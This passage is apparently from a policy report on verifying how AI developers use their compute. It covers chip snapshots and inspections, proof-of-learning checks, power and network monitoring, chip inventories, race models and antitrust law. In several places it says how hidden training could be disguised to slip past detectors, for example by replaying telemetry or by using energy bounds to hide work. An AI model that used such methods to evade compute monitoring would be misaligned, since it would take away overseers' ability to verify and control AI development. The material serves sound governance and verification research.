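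The two percentages show that a company can sort its research compute, at least for one week. They are shares of R&D compute, so they don't give the share of all compute that went to capabilities. If R&D took 68% of Anthropic's compute, as in the example, AI-driven research would account for about 8% of the total, more than half of a 15% allowance. If R&D took 40%, AI-driven research would account for just under 5%. Anthropic's definition of safety work may also be looser than Dean and Larsen's, which would make the 6% too high by their standard. Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies coordinate on pacing, so the July snapshot would be useful as a baseline.

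OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. OpenAI's next report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), put the median at $2,400 a day. That fits the trend Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

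A rival could not turn the $2,400 into a share of OpenAI's compute. At $2 an hour per chip, it would rent 50 H100s for a day, but customer prices include a profit margin, so the real number of chips is probably smaller. The total also depends on the average use per researcher and the number of researchers. In August the heaviest tenth of users each used more than ten times as much as the median, so the average could be several times the median. The figure covers only the agents, not the experiments they start, which may take far more compute.

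The growth rate is more useful because it shows how quickly a report would go out of date. A use of compute that doubles every month grows by about 40% in two weeks and by a factor of eight in a quarter. If AI agents used 3% of a company's compute at the start of a quarter and their use grew at that rate while the company's total compute stayed the same, they would use 24% by the end. With reports every two weeks, rivals would learn that the agents' share had passed 15% within days or weeks of it happening, while with quarterly reports they could learn more than two weeks afterward.

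OpenAI says it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and that it will keep reporting even if no law requires it. It has not promised to include a breakdown of all its compute. The August figures for Astra suggest it could provide one, since OpenAI already knew how many chips each class of model was using each week.

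## Technical proof of what chips were used for

OpenAI's figures for Astra, like the logs an auditor reads, come from records the company writes itself. A rival would have more reason to believe the figures if someone could check them against evidence that is harder to fake, such as the contents of the chips' memory or their power use. No company will give a competitor its model, data and code, so researchers have looked for ways to prove a statement such as "this run used less than 10^26 FLOP" while revealing almost nothing else.

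### Snapshots and random inspections

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that much of the later work builds on. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each chip pauses it and copies the part of the model in its memory. The chip stores a hash of the copy, which is a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the copy.
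2. The developer keeps a training record for each run, with the settings, the data in order, and checkpoints saved along the way.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce a training record that leads to it.
4. The inspector repeats small parts of the run to test whether the record is genuine, and then works out the run's total compute from it.

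To protect secrets, the last step runs on a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer first hands over only fingerprints of the record, then loads the record itself onto the cluster, and only the verdict leaves the cluster.

Shavit also worked out how many chips the inspector has to check. If a run occupies a share q of the company's chips for T days, the number to inspect in each period of m days is

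s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−f × m)))] × m / T

where p is the desired chance of catching the run and f is the number of snapshots per chip per day. The term 1 − e^(−f × m) is the chance that a chip has saved at least one snapshot during the period. With a snapshot every ten days and a period of 30 days, it is 95%.

The hidden run described earlier uses 30,000 of a company's million H100s and just exceeds 10^26 FLOP. A randomly chosen chip has a 3% chance of belonging to the run, so each inspection has a 2.85% chance of finding evidence of it, and 80 inspections have a 90% chance of finding some. Snapshots from early in the run prove little, because the company could still have stopped below the ceiling. If the inspector investigates any model that has passed half the ceiling, snapshots are useful for about the last 49 days of the run, so the inspector needs to check about 50 of the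 million chips each month.

Larger runs are easier to detect because they use more chips. Shavit's figures below assume a 90% chance of detecting a run within 30 days of its end and H100s working at peak speed, which minimizes the number of chips the run needs.

| Compute of the run | Inspections a year for 100,000 chips | Inspections a year for 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
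| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could find any training run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had about 280 inspectors at the time. But the number of inspections grows with the world's computing capacity. If capacity grew 3.3-fold in a year, finding runs of that size would take about 770 inspectors.

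The scheme also needs security features that many existing chips lack. Because the same chips can run other heavy calculations, such as climate models, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging until there is a reliable way to recognise training. The guarantee covers only the chips the company lets the inspector monitor.

### Repeating part of a run

An inspector can't test a training record by repeating the whole run. That would take as much computation as the original, and the result would not match, because tiny differences in how chips round and add numbers build up over thousands of steps.

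In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured how closely repeating a training run reproduces the original model. They tested two image-recognition models, each trained on 50,000 small pictures for 200 passes of 390 steps. They repeated the training from the same starting point with the data in the same order, then measured the distance between the repeated model and the original as a percentage of the distance between two models trained independently. After a single step, it was 0.1%. After a whole run of the smaller model, it was about 96%, so an honest repeat was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Forcing the software to do its calculations in a fixed way cut this to 57%, but slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point.

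Short stretches of training can be repeated closely enough to check, and *SciCheck* (2026), a newer framework for spot checks, also relies on this. The compute needed for a check depends on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. If it saves ten in each pass through the data and the inspector repeats one of the ten stretches, checking takes 10% of the original compute. For the hypothetical run, that would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly enough training compute for the EU to presume that a model carries systemic risk. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the compute needed for each check, but a single checkpoint of a large model can fill terabytes of storage.

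Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, so they assumed that a forger would try to use less compute than honest training takes. A developer hiding a run is harder to catch, since it knows the run's true history and might use extra compute to disguise it. Other researchers soon showed that some early schemes of this kind would accept forged records.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added checks that require less computation and can cover every part of a training run. One relies on a language model being briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. If a record claims that the model trained on certain pages between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should show this small improvement on those pages. Another check requires the developer to derive the model's random starting values and the order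 of the data from a fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing even one item would change the entire order, so the developer can't easily design a false dataset that leads to a model it already has.

The checks were tested on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints, and on published models with up to a billion parameters. Testing 1% of the data added 1.3% to the compute needed for training, which would be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the hypothetical run. The checks caught records that joined two separate runs and records that contained made-up checkpoints.

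The most relevant test for a compute report is whether the checks detect training that the developer left out. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more data to one of the 18 stretches, which raises total compute by less than 3%, the memory test did not detect it. But the model's parameters had moved unusually far in that stretch, and repeating the stretch exposed the discrepancy. A modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would still escape detection, but that much hidden compute would hardly matter unless the reported total was already close to the ceiling.

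### Security features and network taps

Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examined what governments would need to verify an agreement if they didn't trust each other at all. It describes six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The three that depend on people need little new technology, but the three that depend on equipment could probably be evaded until researchers solve many problems.

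Security features in the chip could give the most detailed evidence. A chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model, and developers have already released a limited version of this as open-source software. Many AI chips also support confidential computing, in which two parties agree on a program and the chip runs it on encrypted data and reveals only the result. The UK AI Security Institute piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot ran safety tests on a model in private and did not check how much compute had gone into it, but a compute check would need the same kind of privacy.

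Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

An alternative is to put the security in a separate device attached to the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how such devices could confirm a training run's compute, amount of data, number of parameters and some claims about reinforcement learning. If few devices were available, inspectors could use them only to test finished models, which would leave the training compute unverified.

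A network tap would copy a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and an inspector would compare the sample with the work the company declared. Tapping all the traffic between chips would require redesigned hardware, and the inspector would need the key to read encrypted traffic.

The counters built into network equipment are too crude to replace a tap. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used to develop language models, found that the counters add up all the traffic in a section of the cluster, so nobody could assign it to individual jobs. During one job, traffic through part of the network swung between 255 and 627 gigabytes a second within a few seconds, and some of it came from another job on six other machines. Readings taken once a minute also smoothed out the bursts that accompany training steps.

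### Reading the power supply

Chips already measure their own power, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports using nine of these readings, taken once a second, to recognise training with about 98% accuracy. Taking the readings didn't measurably slow the chips, whereas a monitoring method based on a more detailed tool added 1,200–5,300% to the running time. Detection fell to 43% when training was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect. The company's own software also reports the readings, so the company could replay old ones while the chip did something else.

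In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing, and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28–69%. After learning from other disguises, the detector caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time with an additional rule.

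A detector that has to recognise training may miss training disguised in a way nobody anticipated. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the work the company is allowed to do and flagged everything else. On one H200 running a very small model, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

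That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate a million chips would produce about 2.7 million false alarms a day. An inspector would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that raise them together for days, as they would during a large training run. The method also depends on honest recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

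A meter on a whole building would be much easier to install than a million probes. In synchronous training, all the chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with each step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The strongest disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a day the method caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, training with this disguise needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

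Those results are encouraging because cheating would be risky and expensive. But in the simulation, the main job accounted for 90% of the AI computing power behind the meter. The hidden run would account for a similar share if it had a building to itself. If it shared a much larger site with other work, inspectors would probably need meters on smaller groups of chips. The method also detects any load with a similar rhythm, so inspectors would still need to investigate an alarm.

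Power is much less useful for measuring how much computing took place. The energy of a single operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values it multiplies, so the same electricity bill can correspond to very different amounts of compute. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derived a limit on what a company could hide:

hidden operations ≤ [declared operations × (e_max − e_min) + spare overhead energy] / e_hidden

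Here e_max and e_min are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and e_hidden is the lowest possible energy per hidden operation. Suppose a company declares 10^26 operations, which could plausibly take between 1.5 and 1.8 picojoules each, and a hidden operation takes at least 1.2 picojoules. Even with no spare overhead energy, the company could hide 2.5 × 10^25 operations by doing the declared work as efficiently as possible and spending the energy it saved on the hidden work. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the chips have left.

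From measurements on Nvidia's older A100, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that hidden work could reach 116% of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. The 116% is a worst case, but they also found a schedule that hides at least 41%. The limit falls to 5.9% if the inspector can repeat the declared work under the same conditions and the company accepts other restrictions. If the same percentage applied to H100s, a company with a million of them could still hide up to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP over the 93 days of the invented run, enough for more than four runs of 10^26 FLOP.

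### Why reinforcement learning is harder to recognise

Reinforcement learning weakens most of these methods because the model spends much of the time writing text, just as it does for customers. In the invented run's reinforcement learning, writing 3 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and learning from them takes 7.2 × 10^24. If the chips achieve 5% utilisation when writing and 40% when learning, writing takes about 13 million chip-hours and learning takes 5 million. A probe that classified both activities correctly would therefore label 73% of the chip-hours as inference. The company could report those hours as serving customers, and the power readings would be consistent with that report.

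The disguise that worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's detector mixed small model updates with long stretches of text generation, roughly as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Neither they nor Kimpson recorded any reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it. Reinforcement learning also may not produce a regular rhythm in a building's power use, because the chips generating text and the chips updating the model don't have to run in sync.

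Shavit suggested that developers record a fingerprint of their training data before training starts, to make training records harder to forge. In reinforcement learning, they can't do this for most of the data because the model writes it during training. Choi and colleagues can extend their method to data that arrives in large batches, but say that it doesn't work for reinforcement learning. A developer could still save a fingerprint of each batch of text as the model produces it, and an inspector could check whether that version of the model was likely to have written it. It is unclear how well this would stop a determined forger.

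Inspectors might identify a chip's use better by checking whether its model changes than by monitoring its power use. A chip that generates text for reinforcement learning has to receive new versions of the model repeatedly, while a chip that serves customers can use the same version for weeks. Network taps might detect these updates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests looking for changes to the model in a chip's memory, and rates this as moderately feasible within three years. It is less optimistic about using number formats to recognise training, since developers now use low-precision numbers to train large models as well as to run them.

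### Why every method needs an inventory of chips

Each technique checks a different part of a compute report:

| Technique | Amount of compute | Purpose | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training record with repeat checks | good evidence for each declared run | shows the data and method | none |
| Snapshots and random inspections | through the training record | through the training record | covers monitored chips on the list |
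| Security features in chips | precise, if the security holds | shows the code and data | covers chips with the features |
| Network taps | rough | may separate training from inference | covers the tapped clusters |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | none | separates training from inference | covers the chips with probes |
| Power meter on a building | a loose upper limit | can reveal a large synchronous run | covers the metered building |
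| Chip inventory | an upper limit | none | covers every chip on the list |

Technical methods for proving what chips were used for mostly distinguish training from inference. A cap on capabilities research needs a finer distinction, and Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification too coarse even for rules that ban specific types of development. An experiment on detecting deceptive models could produce the same power readings as one on improving models' mathematical ability.

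The last column shows why an inventory is essential. If the hidden run uses 30,000 chips that are missing from the list, a random inspection cannot find it, however many chips the inspector checks. Better sensors would not help, because nobody would have attached them to those chips.

Inspections can find chips that are on the list but not where they should be. If a company had secretly moved 30,000 of its million listed chips, checking 100 at random would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing chip. Inspectors have to start at the factories to find chips that were never listed. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make efficient training chips in 2023, and proposed tracking each chip from the factory to its owner and recording every resale. An international body would have to run the list, since no company or single government can watch every factory.

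Tracing chips that have already left the factory is much harder. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could trace many of them, but the hidden run needs only 0.15% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

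## When knowing a rival's compute helps an agreement and when it harms one

Inspectors don't have to find every hidden chip for an agreement to hold, but they have to find enough of them to make cheating a bad bet. A developer that looks only to its own advantage will keep a promise when

chance of being caught × loss if caught ≥ gain from cheating

Suppose a secret training run is worth 10 to a company, and the company keeps that gain even if someone catches it. If it is caught, it loses 40, mainly because its rivals go back to racing. The company will comply if the chance of detection is at least 10/40, or 25%. If the rivals would do little more than protest, and the loss were only 12, the chance would have to be at least 83%.

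### How measurement error weakens the threat

Errors in compute figures can hide a violation or make a compliant company appear to have broken the agreement. Suppose two companies agree to a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP per training run. One trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the other secretly uses 2 × 10^26. An assessor estimates the compute used in each run, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

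The assessor could accuse any company whose estimate is above the ceiling. That would catch most cheats but also accuse many honest companies. In the last column, the assessor accuses a company only if its estimate exceeds a higher threshold, set so that the honest company has a 5% chance of being accused.

| 90% of estimates are within | Honest company accused (estimate above ceiling) | Cheat caught (estimate above ceiling) | Cheat caught (5% false accusations) |
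|---|---|---|---|
| a factor of 1.5 | 18% | over 99% | 98% |
| a factor of 3 | 37% | 85% | 39% |
| a factor of 10 | 44% | 69% | 16% |
| a factor of 31 | 46% | 63% | 11% |

The last three rows match the grades Epoch AI gives its estimates. If deterrence requires a 25% chance of detection, an estimate within a factor of 3 is accurate enough under the stricter rule, but one within a factor of 10 is not.

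False accusations also change the condition itself. If honest companies sometimes pay the penalty too, complying protects a company only by the difference between the two chances:

(chance of catching a cheat − chance of accusing an honest company) × loss ≥ gain

With errors of up to a factor of 10 and the looser rule, the difference is 69% − 44% = 25%, which is just enough. But an honest company would then expect to lose more than 17 from false accusations, so it would have little reason to sign. A high estimate is more useful as grounds for an inspection than for a penalty, because an honest company has to let the inspectors in but loses only some time if it can clear itself.

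### Why information can make a race more dangerous

More information about a rival makes cheating easier to catch, but it can also make companies race harder if they have no agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows the second effect in a simple model where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

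A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do.

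Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, and the stronger team has a capability of 1.5. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger one sets its safety at half its capability, or 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. If both capabilities are public, it sets its safety equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Against a rival at 0.3, it takes full precautions and the risk is zero. Against a rival at 1.3, it cuts its safety to 0.2, because a reckless rival could overtake it if it took more precautions, and the risk rises to 80%.

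The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived average over all possible capabilities. For two teams, they give these risks of disaster:

| μ | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A developer already knows how much compute it has, so publishing compute figures would be like moving from private information (the fourth column) to public information (the fifth). That raises the risk in the second and third rows but lowers it in the last, where the teams are less hostile and skimping on safety matters more relative to capability. The risk under public information also rises with the number of competitors. With a μ of 2 and an enmity of 1, it is 42% for two teams and 67% for five.

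The teams in this model act only once, so they can't make an agreement, check whether a rival keeps it and respond if it doesn't. The result is an argument against publishing figures while a race continues, but it has little bearing on using them to verify a slowdown. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

### When a small lead decides the race

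Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced this with a contest in which luck plays a part:

chance that team 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) / [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

Here k is a team's capability minus its safety, and m is how decisive the race is. A team that leads by 0.2 in k wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and more than 99% if m is 30. The older model is the case in which m is infinite.

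Emery-Xu and colleagues found that with public information, teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut their precautions drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is very decisive, meaning that luck has little influence on who wins. In the case they plot, public information is more dangerous than private information when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6, and safer below that. When luck matters a lot, a team gains little by cutting corners, even against an equal rival.

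The Cold War offers examples of both effects. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had 4, so better information might have calmed that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed Americans how far the Soviet satellite program had come, and President Eisenhower sped up a US satellite program he had given low priority. These examples fit the model, but they are too few to test it.

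Whether knowing a rival's compute helps or harms an agreement among AI developers depends on how close they are and how much a small lead is worth. Epoch AI's ranges for the chip fleets of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic overlap, so exact figures might show that the three are nearly level. If AI increasingly builds its own successors, a small lead could grow quickly, which would make the race more decisive. Both are reasons for caution about publishing figures before an agreement exists. But compute is only a rough guide to ability, so a compute report would reveal less about the gap between companies than either model assumes.

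### When rivals can respond

Information about a rival looks much more helpful in two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, where companies can watch each other over time. One of them, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models two companies whose progress risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Either company can stop for good, but its rival learns of this only after a delay. Until then, the rival keeps advancing, so the company that stopped falls behind and remains in danger.

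If it takes long enough to detect whether a rival has stopped, it can be rational for both companies never to stop, which makes disaster certain. Fast enough detection rules this out. But monitoring that is only somewhat faster can make things worse if each company has moderate doubts about whether its rival would ever stop. Each may wait for proof that the other has stopped, whereas with slower monitoring it would have stopped immediately.

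Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead let companies slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the companies' top speed, and companies that pace themselves stay level with it. If a company can hide its internal progress for a time L, it can race for that long and build up a lead of

L × (1 − g)

If g is 0.4, a company that its rivals can check only every 91 days could gain a lead equal to 55 days of progress at top speed. With a report every 14 days, the lead would be about 8 days. Shorter delays make cheating less attractive, so companies can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. The paper suggests an embedded evaluator such as METR as one way to do this. But when the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits from getting ahead, both companies race even if each can see everything the other does.

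### Enough openness, but not too much

Revealing progress to a competitor also has drawbacks. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the same problem has prevented most agreements to limit weapons. An agreement must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping to the agreement.

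Their model contains a fuller version of the detection condition. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, a state will not arm in secret if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the state's chance of getting the new weapon in one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, G is what the weapon would gain the state compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side includes λ because success becomes public at once and also ends the agreement.

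With S = 20, G = 50 and k = 1, monitoring must catch at least 31% of failed attempts if a secret attempt has a 20% chance of success in each period, and 92% if that chance is 40%. An agreement on AI would similarly need much closer monitoring if a hidden project could produce a decisive advantage within weeks. These figures are optimistic because the model assumes that monitors never accuse an honest state.

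Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. In practice, inspectors also learn other things. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow its government. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but Britain resisted the inspections that broader limits would have required.

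Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre without entering it, as they can with a warship. Checking what the chips inside are doing is harder to do safely, because the logs that would show it are kept close to a company's most valuable secrets. Reporting compute can also reveal sensitive information. Now that OpenAI has published the loss of each model, adding training compute would help rivals work out how efficiently it trains. Advance notice of a run would suggest when the next product might arrive, and a breakdown of compute by use would show which research a company is prioritising.

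Pachocki acknowledged this drawback when OpenAI released its loss figures. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the post as saying that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", though Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan, who noted that developers rarely share such data, published Anthropic's curve "in kind". Exchanging figures in small steps like this limits how much either company exposes before the other responds.

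Companies can also limit who sees the figures. METR's redactions came from the same fear of helping competitors, but METR itself saw the evidence. If an assessor or a technical proof showed rivals only whether a run was under the ceiling, they would learn much less than from a published figure. Checking a cap on capabilities research, though, would require companies to trust the assessor with far more, including their research code.

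### When sharing figures could break competition law

Even an exchange that suits both companies may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could place a coordinated pause in AI development in this category.

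Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by tests of dangerous capabilities, since AI could cause catastrophic harm to people who never bought anything from these companies. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. Verification makes the legal problem worse, because notification duties, checks and penalties for cheating all help to prove that an agreement exists.

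Sharing the figures could be a separate violation. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the Justice Department has argued in court that exchanging information can violate Section 1 without proof that the companies agreed to fix prices. It has said the same of exchanges that report only aggregated data. European authorities are also pursuing cases over information exchanges, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

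By this reasoning, the riskiest exchange would probably be a private one between companies about planned runs, since a planned run hints at a future product. A company that decides alone to publish its past compute is safer, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. Public statements carry some risk too. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September, four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, treating Amodei's September essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as acceptance.

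Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs' claims are only allegations, but a plaintiff could make similar ones about two companies that publish matching compute figures.

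The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests.

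### Intermediaries, ranges and delays

Companies could reduce the legal risk by sharing less. Federal guidance for health care, withdrawn in 2023, treated some exchanges of price and cost data as safe if a third party collected the data, the figures were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed to each statistic, with none accounting for more than 25% of it. The guidance never covered AI, and the five largest AI developers would not have met the 25% limit anyway. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 28% of their combined compute and Google DeepMind about 26%. An average across five companies also would not show whether any one of them had kept its promise.

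Developers can protect secrets by reporting compute as a range, without making a ceiling harder to check, as long as one boundary of the range falls exactly at the ceiling. If the ceiling is 10^26 FLOP, a report of "between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP" shows compliance, but "between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP" doesn't, because the true figure could be on either side of the ceiling.

Reporting delays do more damage. If rivals saw every figure six months late, a company could break the ceiling and use the resulting model for that long before they knew. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with g at 0.4, that delay would allow a lead of more than three and a half months.

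An intermediary avoids that problem, because it can check exact, current figures and report only whether each developer is complying. The Frontier Model Forum could host one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies already share information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. This is a weak precedent, because that sharing protects the companies' products, whereas a pacing agreement would restrict the companies.

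Felstead considers separate contracts with a shared auditor more defensible than a direct agreement between companies. But if one company's failed test forces the others to pause, the arrangement still works like a joint limit on output. An intermediary therefore does more to make exchanging figures lawful than to make the slowdown lawful.

Clearer official guidance would help, and the Justice Department and the FTC have opened a public inquiry into how competitors may collaborate. In a comment to that inquiry, the International Center for Law & Economics notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only publicly released models in a 2025 joint safety evaluation, and cites an argument that antitrust concerns may discourage them from going further. Federal guidance would not bind state attorneys general, however.

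Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. The same law could require developers to report their compute to a regulator, so they would not have to exchange the figures with each other.
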